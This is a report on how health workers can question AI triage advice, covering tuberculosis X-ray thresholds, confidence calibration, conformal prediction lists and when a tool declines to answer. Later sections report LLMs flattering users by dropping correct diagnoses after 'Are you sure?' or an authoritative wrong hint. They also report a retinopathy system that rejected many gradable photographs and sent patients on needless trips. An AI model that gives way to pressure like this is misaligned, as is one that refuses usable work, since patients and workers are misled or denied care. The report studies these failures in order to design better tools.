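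The table can't show how many cases the threshold of 28 was already missing. Before the change to 32, only 53 people with scores from 24 to 27 had given sputum, and one of them tested positive (1.9%). Among people who scored 28 to 31, 1.5% tested positive. One case is weak evidence, but these results don't suggest that tuberculosis is much rarer just below 28.

Carnimeo and colleagues also interviewed ten health workers who used the software or acted on its scores, and five people involved in planning. One worker rated their confidence in the software at 70 out of 100, because some X-rays came back negative when "we can clearly see that there is something there". Another wished they could have people below the threshold tested, but added that this uses resources, "so maybe not". Staff at first resisted a higher threshold, but accepted it after seeing how few positive results came from the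 lowest scores.

Some staff were comfortable with missing a few people because they expected anyone with tuberculosis to get worse and come back. This is less reassuring in Tondo than elsewhere, because many residents work at the port and soon move on, so they may leave before they get worse. Staff also wanted quick test results because residents move on so soon.

Staff in the Manila project had the unusual ability to question the threshold itself, and the team reviewed it with them using the project's data. This is probably the most effective way to contest a CAD score, because a new threshold applies to every later patient. But these staff included radiologists and doctors, and a worker who only asks the symptom questions may never see the data or attend the meeting.

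### Symptoms or score

Many programmes already include the simplest way for a worker to disagree with a low score. In KwaZulu-Natal and Manila, anyone with symptoms gave sputum even if the software scored their X-ray as normal. Under this rule, either symptoms or a high score is enough, so the worker doesn't have to dispute a low one.

The rule also protects patients from the worker's mistakes. With the fever tool, a worker who cancelled even a small share of correct referrals could do more harm than good. Here she can only add referrals, so the worst result is an unnecessary test. She still needs to ask the questions properly, because a hurried "no cough?" can make the patient miss this second chance at referral.

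How much the rule helps depends on how many people with tuberculosis have symptoms. WHO estimates that asking about any symptom finds 71% of cases and that looking for signs of tuberculosis on an X-ray finds 85%. If the two miss people independently, using both would find

1 − (1 − 0.71) × (1 − 0.85) = 0.96,

or 96% of cases. In KwaZulu-Natal, though, only 20 of the 99 people with tuberculosis reported a symptom. The rule rescued four people who had scored below 25. With a threshold of 39, the score would have missed 17 people. The rule would have rescued the same four and probably about two of the other 13, if they had symptoms about as often as everyone else with tuberculosis.

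The rule does not help the man with a score of 30, who feels well. The worker could learn that he lives with someone on tuberculosis treatment, but neither "symptoms" nor "score" covers that.

### A doctor's second opinion

Viet Nam's tuberculosis programme gave doctors more discretion to act on such facts. Between 2020 and 2022, it X-rayed 96,631 people in community campaigns aimed at groups at higher risk, such as older people and those living with a tuberculosis patient. Doctors could order a sputum test for someone with a normal X-ray if they were concerned about the person's symptoms or risk factors.

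The doctors did this for 1,200 people, and 35 of them (2.9%) had tuberculosis. Among people with an abnormal X-ray who took the test, the figure was 7.9%. The doctors' extra tests therefore found tuberculosis less often, but the doctors were far from choosing people at random, since only about 1.2% of everyone X-rayed had a positive test. Of the 35 people with tuberculosis, 23 had no symptoms, so a rule based on symptoms alone would have missed them.

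These results are limited evidence about overruling software, because only 15 of the 35 cases come from the two years when the software was in use. The other 20 come from 2020, when the doctors worked without CAD and were in effect going beyond their own reading of the X-ray. The researchers ran the software on those X-rays afterwards. Physicians also made all of these decisions, so we can infer little about what a worker with a few weeks of training would do with the same freedom.

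The programme tried two ways of combining doctors with qXR, software that scores X-rays from 0 to 1. In 2021, the software screened X-rays first at three sites, with a threshold of 0.40, and doctors read only those it flagged. At two other sites, doctors read every X-ray alongside the software, which used a threshold of 0.60 to limit false alarms. The higher threshold made sense because a doctor could catch what the software missed. In 2022, all sites changed to the software-first model, mainly because it was easier to run in a van.

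That year the software flagged 5,033 X-rays and the doctors called 4,083 abnormal. Since the doctors were supposed to read only flagged images, they seem to have cleared about 950 people, or 19% of those flagged. Most of these people never had a sputum test, so nobody knows how many of them had tuberculosis. The doctors may have spared hundreds of people a needless test or sent home several who were ill.

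The overall figures don't show which arrangement is better. The programme used 19 tests per case found in 2021 and 13 in 2022, and it found about as many cases per 100,000 X-rays in both years. But the 2022 campaigns took place only in the south, where twice as large a share of people had symptoms.

The South African survey shows the risk of letting a doctor cancel a referral. Its radiologist, who had more than 35 years of local experience, read the X-rays of 19 of the 99 confirmed cases as normal. The survey still found these cases because symptoms or even a low X-ray score qualified a person for a test. Fifteen of the 19 had no symptoms, and they would have gone home untested if the radiologist had been able to cancel referrals for people without symptoms.

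His objections to low scores were useful, even when they came too late for the patient in the van. He read every X-ray within a week, and staff visited people whose X-rays he found abnormal but whose scores were below the threshold. These disagreements persuaded the team to lower the threshold from 60 to 25. *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software for interpreting chest X-ray* (Creswell, Vo and colleagues, 2023) describes a more deliberate way to use such disagreements. For a short time, a reader and the software both assess every X-ray, and anyone flagged by either has a sputum test. If the people flagged only by the reader turn out not to have tuberculosis, the software's threshold is low enough.

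### Heatmaps and repeat X-rays

A heatmap colours the area of the X-ray where the software found something, but it doesn't establish that the cause is tuberculosis. Creswell and colleagues collected experiences from nine countries and found that some general practitioners liked seeing where the possible abnormalities were. Others struggled to make sense of a high score when the patient had a different problem, such as a collapsed lung.

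A heatmap is even less useful to a worker who can't read X-rays. The ASHAs in the jaundice study thought the coloured areas were the diseased parts of the baby. That interpretation would be closer to the truth for a chest X-ray, but the worker still couldn't tell a healed scar from an active infection. The heatmap also can't show her an abnormality that the software missed. It may well help her explain to a patient why he needs a test, but it could also make a false alarm more convincing.

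High scores can mislead clinicians too. Creswell and colleagues report that some clinicians relied on them to diagnose tuberculosis without a positive sputum test, while others distrusted the software and may have missed cases. A patient with tuberculosis can test negative if he can't cough up enough sputum or has very few bacteria in it, so a doctor sometimes has good reason to treat him anyway. A high score alone isn't a good reason to treat, because WHO recommends CAD for deciding whom to test, not for diagnosis.

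Another way to question a result is to repeat the X-ray, which makes sense when the first image is poor, for example because the patient moved or a necklace covers part of a lung. The radiographer can usually see this without any knowledge of tuberculosis. Ideally, she should decide whether to repeat the X-ray before the score appears. If she repeats only the X-rays whose scores surprise her, she risks making the same mistake as the health workers who planned to keep scanning a baby until the app's result matched their own judgment.

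Sometimes the software returns no score. In the 2024 comparison by Worodria and colleagues, CAD4TB gave an error or an invalid result for 2.1% of people, and a Vietnamese product called DrAid did so for 2.5%. The researchers left these people out of their analysis, but a clinic needs a rule for them, such as taking a new X-ray, then doing a sputum test if the second attempt also fails. None of the studies described here measured how often a repeat X-ray changes the decision. Patients who score close to the threshold would be the most likely to get a different decision.

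### Should the software decide alone?

In many places, X-rays would go unread without software. In 2022, the public health service in Adamawa State, Nigeria, had two radiologists for about 4.5 million people. The South African survey ran its X-ray machine and computer on solar power and scored images without an internet connection. Software also applies the same standard all day, whereas Creswell and colleagues note that human readers get tired and often disagree with one another, or even with their own earlier readings.

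The software is accurate enough to make the case a serious one. In South Africa, version 6 with a threshold of 48 would have found 76 cases with 1,997 tests, while the radiologist found 80 with 2,002. With a threshold of 47, the software would have found two more cases than the radiologist, with 346 more tests. A worker with no training in reading X-rays cannot match that accuracy. Even the much better trained workers in Kano showed almost no ability to tell the LLM's good suggestions about laboratory tests from its bad ones.

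A fixed threshold is also simple, so programmes can give the decision about sputum tests to lay workers, which Creswell and colleagues count among the main attractions of CAD. If each worker used her own judgement instead, patients with the same score might be treated differently depending on who was in the van that day. A cautious worker could also run out of tests partway through the day.

The software analyses only the X-ray, so its score doesn't reflect whether the patient has lost weight, has had tuberculosis before or lives with someone who has it now. It may give a low tuberculosis score to a patient with another serious lung disease. WHO tells programmes to keep human readers for children and for X-rays that suggest a different illness. If the software stops working at a site with no human reader, screening stops.

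The case for the software is mostly about how well it reads images, while the case for discretion is mostly about what a health worker can learn by asking the patient. A programme could therefore leave the image to the software and let the worker refer a patient because of his history, as long as she states the reason. Some research systems learn which X-rays to pass to a human reader, but the programmes in South Africa, Manila and Viet Nam all used fixed rules.

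Some of these reasons are common enough to become rules. If the list included living with a tuberculosis patient alongside cough and fever, the man with a score of 30 would get his test without an override, leaving discretion for cases the list doesn't cover.

It would still use up tests. If a laboratory can handle only 30 a day, each test a worker adds takes one from somebody else, most sensibly the person with the lowest score above the threshold. She finds more cases only if the people she picks have tuberculosis more often than the people they replace. In Manila, 3.5% of those who scored 32 to 35 tested positive, so the rate among her picks would need to be at least that high. The Vietnamese doctors' rate was 2.9%, but in a population where tuberculosis was much less common. Whether a frontline worker could match them is unknown.

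A programme could find out by reserving two of the 30 daily tests for people below the threshold. The Manila site ran about three sessions a week, so this would give roughly 300 results a year, compared with the 53 the team had for scores just below 28. The worker should choose half of these people, and the programme should pick the rest at random. Her choices would show whether her judgement adds anything, and the random ones would show how many cases the threshold is missing.

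## How should a triage tool show that it is unsure?

A triage tool will probably help a frontline worker more if it gives her one fact she can check than if it shows its confidence. Seeing an AI's confidence can help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones without improving their decisions, because they have no other way to find the answer. Many tools show neither their confidence nor a fact to check. In a tuberculosis screening van, for example, a man who scores just below the threshold goes home with the same result as a man whose X-ray is clear.

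### What "80% sure" should mean

A tool's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. If the tool marks 100 cases "80% sure", it should be right in about 80 of them.

LLMs' stated confidence has tended not to match their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, from science trivia to law-school logic puzzles. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of success at 34%, but the true chance was under 10%. On these age questions, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, missed perfect calibration by about 4 percentage points on average,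 compared with 15 for the others. Newer models may do better still.

But good calibration is not enough. The invented fever tool would be perfectly calibrated if it marked every output "81% sure", its overall accuracy. Yet its "treat at home" outputs are right 99% of the time and its "refer" outputs only 33% of the time, and the worker needs to know whether she is looking at the reliable kind.

Giving each output its own percentage creates another problem, because a worker who isn't used to percentages may assume that anything below half means no and ignore "Refer: 33% sure". Referral still makes sense at that level, since missing a sick child does far more harm than a wasted trip. Some workers may not recognise the number as a chance at all, like the ASHAs who took "95% confidence" for a body temperature.

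Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* that a score of 0.82 is not necessarily an 82% probability. The same is true of CAD scores. A probability needs a defined outcome, a time period, a reference population, and evidence that the predictions match what happens. The population matters because, as with the fever tool, a "refer" output is right less often where fewer children need referral. A number calibrated in a busy hospital could therefore be several times too high in a village.

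### Doubt that the worker can settle

The worker can reduce some of the doubt in the feverish boy's case by asking about medicines, counting his breaths, or taking his temperature again when the syrup has worn off. But she can't reduce every doubt. On the first day of a fever, a child with malaria can look the same as a child with a passing virus, and without a malaria test, she can't tell them apart by questioning the mother.

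A percentage mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. It can also miss the first kind completely, because a model calculates its confidence from the facts it has. If the syrup isn't mentioned, 37.8°C looks reassuring and nothing lowers the model's confidence. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that measures the two separately. The model has to give the probability that its diagnosis is right "based only on the information provided", and separately answer yes or no to whether it needs more information. In a triage app, a "yes" could prompt a question to the worker.

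If nobody can resolve a doubt during the visit, it still needs a plan. Di Palma and colleagues propose that the plan include a named person or service, a time for review, and the symptoms for which the patient should return sooner.

### Numbers, colours and lists

A tool could show a one-in-three chance that a child needs the clinic in any of these ways:

| Form | What the worker sees |
|---|---|
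| Percentage | "33% chance that he needs the clinic" |
| Natural frequency | "Of 3 children like him, 1 needs the clinic" |
| Colour band | A yellow bar |
| Middle category | "Cannot tell" |
| Short list | "Malaria or a cold" |
| Hedge in words | "I'm not sure, but he may need the clinic" |

Natural frequencies are counts of people. Psychologists have found since the 1990s that people, including doctors, often reason better about test results when they get counts instead of percentages. Counts also make advice easier to contest, because a worker who reads "children like him" can ask whether the boy really is like them. He had just been given fever syrup, so the comparison fails if the other children hadn't. But none of the experiments on AI advice described here tested counts, and small risks are still hard to convey. The fever tool's "treat at home" advice is wrong for about one child in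 73, which is harder to picture than one in three.

Colours can be understood without reading, but they already have meanings in a clinic, as the jaundice study showed. A green mark for "sure" could look like good news even when the tool is sure that a baby is severely ill. AI Consult avoids this problem by using colours to show how serious a concern is.

A middle category such as "cannot tell" is easy to understand and say aloud, and it could prevent some bad guesses. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a 200-case test in which several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often. But some leading models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. If a tool sorted cases by that confidence alone, it would not label many of its mistakes "cannot tell".

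Short lists can grow with the tool's doubt. Conformal prediction is a method for building lists that contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a list with two diseases, B and D, at 95% confidence. For 90%, a developer could proceed like this:

1. Collect past cases with known answers, say 99.
2. For each case, take the probability that the model gave to the true answer and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
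3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, list every condition whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

The 90% guarantee holds only if new patients resemble the past ones, and only on average across the sets of past cases the developer might have collected. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few cases. With 19 past cases, the lists have about a 1 in 12 chance of containing the right answer less than 80% of the time. With 99 cases, that chance is below 1%.

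In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which people saw a model's list of possible answers. They identified objects in awkward photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Some saw lists that were longer when the model was less certain, with an average of about two items, and others always saw three items. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but people were more accurate with the variable-length lists in all three tasks.

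Long lists are another matter. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), 599 people labelled photographs, some of which the researchers had altered so that they no longer resembled the model's usual images. Overall, people were right 41% of the time alone, 63% with the model's top answer and 66% with a flexible list. The averages hide large differences:

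| Photographs | No AI | Top answer | Top ten answers | Flexible list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, hard, shorter lists | – | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Altered, easy | – | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Altered, hard, shorter lists | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Altered, hard, longer lists | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

People with a flexible list were only 53% accurate on hard, unaltered photographs when the lists were longer. On hard, altered photographs, even the "shorter" lists averaged 30 items, too many for a health worker to read on a phone. When people with a flexible list mislabelled an unaltered photograph, the right label was on their list 60% of the time. One difficulty, according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), is that a list doesn't show which item is likelier, so readers have to find their own way of choosing.

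This matters less in triage, where the worker chooses an action rather than a diagnosis. If the tool lists "malaria or pneumonia", the child needs the clinic either way. If it lists "malaria or a cold", the worker can't tell from the list whether the child needs the clinic, and referral is the cautious choice. A tool could work out the action from the list itself and show only the action.

### "I'm not sure, but"

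Chatbots can express doubt in ordinary words, and the choice of words changes how people respond. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which 404 people in the United States answered medical questions with links and a web search at hand. Most of them also had help from an AI that was wrong half the time. When some of the AI's answers began with first-person phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people's accuracy rose from 64% to 73%. With impersonal phrases like "It's unclear, but", accuracy rose to 68%, which could be due to chance. People without the AI scored 74%, so the first-person phrases mainly undid the harm caused by the AI's errors. They also made people less willing to use the system.

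Readers tend to be too confident in a model's answer when its explanation doesn't deliberately express doubt. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the probability a model internally assigned to its answer with the confidence people formed from reading its explanation. If you pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

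With the fever tool, this gap could affect how many missed sick children a nurse rechecks. Suppose she rechecks the most doubtful "treat at home" results, and her list includes 72 of the 720 children who can safely stay at home. If doubt follows a bell curve for both right and wrong results, a list based on the model's internal probabilities would also include about four of the 10 sick children the tool missed. A list based on the impressions of people who read the model's explanations would include about two.

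Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then tested answers whose wording ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's internal confidence. Readers were better at judging which of these answers were right, but their own choices on the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When people departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They didn't know enough to choose a better answer, and unlike the people in the earlier hedging experiment, they had no links or web search to consult.

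General warnings are even weaker, because a warning that appears under every answer doesn't help a worker decide which answer to doubt. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about risk lowered people's trust in LLMs for health information but had no clear effect on how confident they felt about deciding when to rely on one.

### Marking the doubtful part of a long answer

A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims, only one of them doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of showing uncertainty with 192 American graduates who did not work in medicine. Each answered eight hard medical questions with help from an LLM that was wrong on four. One group saw a single uncertainty score, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. A control group saw only the answers.

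Shading each word by how likely the model was to produce it increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, perhaps because the unshaded words looked as if someone had approved them. The shading is also a poor guide to truth. A word can be unlikely just because there were several good ways to phrase the sentence.

Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web less often. With a single score, people directed their checking more usefully, searching the web for 51% of the AI's wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. But no format improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

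*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks out a claim, explains what might be wrong with it, and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people used both this system and ordinary confidence marks to check long LLM answers. On average, they took 159 seconds to carry out and record a check with the explanations and 211 seconds with the marks alone. Seventeen said the explanations helped them see what was in question.

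The explanations also had drawbacks. Eight participants found them too long or repetitive, and some stopped reading the unmarked text carefully. One said that if an unmarked sentence contained an error, there was "no way" they would check it. In a village, a prompt to count the boy's breaths could draw the worker's attention away from his stiff neck.

### Why "Are you sure?" is a poor check

A health worker who tries to contest a chatbot's advice by asking "Are you sure?" gives the model no new facts about the patient. Di Palma and colleagues report an evaluation by Samsel and colleagues in which ten LLMs diagnosed written cases and were then asked this question. The models' overall accuracy fell because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

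*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) describes a model that correctly attributed a patient's breathing failure to fat droplets in the blood vessels of the lungs. When asked whether it was sure, the model changed its explanation to a large blood clot, which led it to the wrong answer.

Not all models change their answers this readily. In *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, four chatbots changed between 4% and 8% of their 376 answers when asked, and their overall scores moved by no more than about half a percentage point. *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* found that, on 40 questions, o1-preview changed 12 answers and its score fell from 90% to 78%, while four other models changed none. A model that never changes its answers also repeats its wrong ones, so its "yes" is little evidence that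 an answer is right.

A change of answer may still be a useful warning. The figures for o1-preview imply that all 28 answers it kept were right and that its four original mistakes were among the 12 it changed. But nine of the 12 new answers were wrong, so a worker who sees a chatbot change its answer should pass the case to a nurse, not adopt the second answer. This pattern comes from one older model and a few questions about ethics and communication, so it may not hold for triage.

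Telling the model what somebody else thinks is riskier than asking whether it is sure. *ROUNDS* (2026) tested seven models on 1,035 cases and found that the same wrong suggestion lowered accuracy more when it came from a clinician than from a layperson. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 43.5% after a misleading hint, and to 28.5% when the hint sounded authoritative. If a worker types that the nurse thinks it is malaria, the chatbot may just agree, and the worker will believe she has two independent opinions. It is safer to ask for the model's view first, then add a fact such as the syrup and see whether the advice changes.

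### How sure, or what would change the answer?

These results favour having the tool name a specific fact for the health worker to check. Hedges helped most when people had links and a search engine. Without these, readers recognised doubtful answers but couldn't improve on them. A community health worker seldom has time to search the web, but she can examine the child, question the mother and take a temperature.

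A tool can find which fact to ask about without measuring its confidence. For each question the worker hasn't answered, it tries the plausible answers and checks whether any of them changes the advice. Suppose the app shows "treat at home" for the boy, but would show "refer" if the worker entered that he had taken fever medicine in the last four hours. Then it should ask about medicine before it shows any advice. If neither answer would change the advice, it should skip the question to save her time.

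This often gives a different result from a confidence score. A tool that is evenly split between malaria and pneumonia is very unsure of the diagnosis, but it can recommend the clinic without more facts. With the boy, the tool may be quite sure, yet the answer to one more question could reverse its advice.

One good objection is that the tool can try out only the facts its developers included, and the app in the boy's village has no field for syrup. A chatbot has no fixed list, but its explanation of what would change its advice may be wrong, so developers should check it by changing the fact and running the model again. Also, no experiment described here compared the two approaches among community health workers.

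When no fact can settle a doubt, a plain "cannot tell" with a cautious next step seems better than a percentage. Percentages are still useful in the programme's records, because a supervisor with several hundred results can check whether advice marked "80% sure" is right about 80% of the time. A worker can't check that from a single visit.

### When the advice is spoken or translated

Many of these formats don't work when a phone reads the advice aloud. The health worker can't see a coloured bar or a shaded word, and she has to remember a list while distracted by a crying child. A hedge at the start of a long message is easy to forget by the end, and if she misses the word "not", she will hear "I'm not sure" as "I'm sure". "Cannot tell, take him to the nurse" is safer, because even a worker who hears only the second half knows what to do.

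Translation can remove doubt by turning "may need the clinic" into "needs the clinic". It can also add doubt, as when the Hindi word for "prediction" made one ASHA think of prophecy. The experiments are little help here because Steyvers and colleagues recruited native English speakers, and Villavicencio and colleagues required participants to have a degree and some familiarity with data analysis.

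The wording of a case also affects the tool's accuracy. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) presented the same medical facts to 12 fairly small models in clinical language and in two versions of a patient's own voice. Accuracy fell from 63.5% with clinical language to 54.6% and 53.1% with the patient versions. If a developer calibrates a tool on doctors' notes and a health worker then enters a mother's own words, advice marked "64% sure" may be right only about 54% of the time. The tool would avoid some of this error if it asked for the temperature, the days of illness and the medicines one at a time.

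A programme can check whether workers understand its hedges by using teach-back, which Di Palma and colleagues recommend for patients. The worker listens to the message in her own language, then explains in her own words what she would do and why. If she hears "cannot tell" and says the boy is fine, the wording has failed, even if the translation is accurate.

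## When should the tool decline to answer, and what should it say?

A triage tool should decline to answer when its likely mistakes would do more harm than passing the case to someone else. In a village, that person may be hours away, so a refusal that is harmless in a hospital can leave a sick child without any advice. The worker also needs to know why the tool declined, because her next step depends on the reason.

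### Four reasons to decline

Abstention can mean at least four things. Suppose an app shows "I can't help with this. Please consult a doctor" in every one of these cases:

| Reason | Example | A more useful message |
|---|---|---|
| Poor input | The photo of a child's rash is too dark | "Photo too dark. Take it again near the door." |
| Low confidence | The signs fit malaria and a passing virus equally well | "Cannot tell without a malaria test. Take him to the nurse today." |
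| Outside the tool's scope | The baby is three weeks old, and the tool covers children from two months | "Not made for babies under two months. Use the newborn card." |
| Policy | The worker asks a chatbot for the dose of an injected drug | "This app does not give doses. Call the nurse." |

If the tool gives only the generic message, the worker with the dark photo may send a family on a fifteen-kilometre trip that a second photo would have avoided. The worker with the newborn may keep changing the age until the app gives an answer, much as the health workers in the pneumonia study planned to keep scanning. Adding facts won't help the worker who wants a dose, because policy blocks the answer even if the model could give it, and only the programme can change that policy. ASHABot answers some questions with "I don't know", which is no better than the generic message unless something follows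 it.

The tool should check for danger signs such as convulsions first, so that a request for a better photo never delays an urgent referral. It should then check that the input is usable and within scope before considering the model's confidence, because a model can assign high confidence to an irrelevant photo.

### The cost of a mistake and the cost of passing a case on

The idea of letting a classifier reject a case is old. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace it to a 1970 paper by Chow. In its simplest form, let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *E* the harm if it is, and *D* the cost of deferring, which means leaving the decision to someone else. The tool should abstain if

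*p* × *E* > *D*, or equivalently *p* > *D* / *E*.

Take a child for whom the tool is about to show "treat at home", with a 5% chance of being wrong. The costs below are invented, on a scale where leaving a seriously ill child at home costs 100:

| | Clinic with a doctor next door | Village hours from a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a wrong "treat at home" | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of deferring | 1 (a short wait) | 10 (bus fare, a day's wages, a hard journey) |
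| Decline if the chance of error is above | 1% | 10% |
| Expected harm of answering | 5 | 5 |
| Decision | Decline | Answer |

The same tool should decline in one place and answer in the other, even when it is equally sure about the same child. The "treat at home" advice from the invented fever tool described earlier is wrong for 1.4% of children. That is above the clinic's limit, so the doctor next door should see every child unless the tool can pick out the safer cases.

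Distance doesn't always favour answering, though. A mistake may also do more harm in the village, because the family can't easily come back if the child gets worse at night. If that raised the harm to 300, the loss from answering would be 15, and the tool should decline there too.

The rule also assumes that whoever takes over gets the decision right. If the village has no phone signal and the father has taken the motorbike, the worker may have to decide alone when the tool declines. If she is wrong in 15% of such cases, declining would lead to 15 errors per 100 cases, compared with 5 if the tool answered.

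In the village, the rule matters only when the tool would otherwise advise "treat at home". If deferring means a trip to the clinic, replacing "refer" with "cannot tell" doesn't save anyone a journey. If the worker could instead phone a nurse, at a cost of 2, the limit would fall from 10% to 2%, and the tool should hand this child's case to the nurse. A programme can therefore use a more cautious tool when help is easier to reach.

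All of this requires a realistic *p*. An overconfident model will answer when it should decline. Even a well-calibrated model will not account for a fever syrup that nobody has mentioned.

### Learning when to defer

Instead of relying on the AI's confidence alone, a developer can use past cases to find out where people do better than the AI. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe a system called CoDoC, whose final version appeared in 2023. It sits on top of an existing product and needs only the product's scores. A developer builds it like this:

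1. Collect past cases with the AI's score, a clinician's own reading, and the true answer from a laboratory test.
2. Estimate how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score. Smooth the estimates across neighbouring scores, because confirmed cases are few.
3. Decide how much a missed case matters compared with a false alarm.
4. Defer at the scores where the clinician does better, and use the AI's answer elsewhere.

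The researchers tried this on chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Everyone had taken a sputum test, and radiologists and five commercial products had read the X-rays. With three of the products, CoDoC cleared more of the people without tuberculosis while catching about as many cases. The largest gain raised the share cleared from 62.7% to 67.7%, or 50 fewer needless sputum tests per 1,000 people without the disease. This required a radiologist to read about one X-ray in four.

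The two strongest products gained nothing from deferral. Deferral still hardly helped when Dvijotham and colleagues let the system learn from the X-rays they were testing it on, which should have inflated its results. These products were much better than the radiologists, so there were few scores at which a second reader would help.

If CoDoC were trained on the readings of frontline workers who can't interpret X-rays, it would almost never defer to them. It would also ignore anything they learn by questioning the patient, because it learns only from the score and the final reading.

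### What people do when the AI hands over

The Dhaka results come from old readings, so they depend on the assumption that a radiologist would read a deferred X-ray like any other. Bondi and colleagues tested that kind of assumption with 198 people online. The volunteers judged whether there was an animal in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, which the researchers had picked so that its guess was right for half. Each volunteer saw some photographs with no message, some with a note that the AI had deferred, some with its guess, and some with both.

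People did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but not what it had guessed. They were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% without any message. The researchers suggest that the message made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate. When people saw only the AI's guess and it was wrong, they were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance.

"Cannot tell, but probably a cold" would therefore be a poor message, because the worker will remember the guess. But Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact results to hold for other tasks or for experts. A later experiment with clinicians went less well.

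*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* asked 259 American clinicians to treat written cases of sudden breathing failure. The AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For one group, it withheld the wrong predictions, and a few right ones, and showed "the model defers to you" in their place. These are the results for the conditions where that happened or would have happened:

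| | No AI | Prediction shown, usually wrong | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The conditions still on the screen may instead have come to mind more easily.

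Clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool missed 13 percentage points more treatments with AI than without it, while those who had used one missed only 2 points more. Experience may help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians. The 13-point figure is more relevant to a CHW in her first month with an app.

When the AI declined to answer, Bondi's volunteers had to judge a whole photograph without it, whereas these clinicians got a list with one line missing. A triage app that shows "malaria: likely" and nothing about pneumonia could easily make a worker forget pneumonia. Showing "Pneumonia: not checked. Count his breaths" would be safer, because it leaves the decision to her and also gives her a task.

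### Rejected photographs in Thailand

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google system that declined to answer too often. Nurses in 11 Thai clinics photographed the eyes of people with diabetes to look for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Before the system was introduced, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an eye doctor for review. The system was supposed to grade the photograph immediately.

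In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. It was strict because a blurred photograph can hide disease. But the clinics were busy, and few had a room nurses could darken. Patients with rejected photographs were supposed to see a specialist, often at another facility and on another day.

Some nurses were annoyed because they could read the rejected photographs themselves. Most felt able to tell whether there was any retinopathy, though not how severe it was. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* also reports that slow internet connections delayed screening or forced clinics to rebook patients, and notes concern about patients' wasted time, money and travel.

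Under the abstention rule, the tool's limit suited a place where a second look is easy to get. The clinics already had one, because an eye doctor could review the photograph without the patient having to travel. Nurses also could not contest the refusal, because they had no way to tell the system that a photograph was good enough.

Accuracy studies can hide this problem by leaving out photographs that can't be graded. Google's earlier test in Thailand, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), analysed 25,326 "gradable" photographs. Suppose a tool catches 90% of disease in the photographs it accepts but rejects 21% of all photographs, and disease is equally common in both groups. By itself, the tool then catches only 71% of all disease. Detecting disease in the rejected patients depends on whether they make the trip.

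### The rules behind a chatbot's refusals

A chatbot's refusals come partly from its developer's general rules. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about their uncertainty, strengthen people's ability to choose and act for themselves, and follow relevant professional norms.

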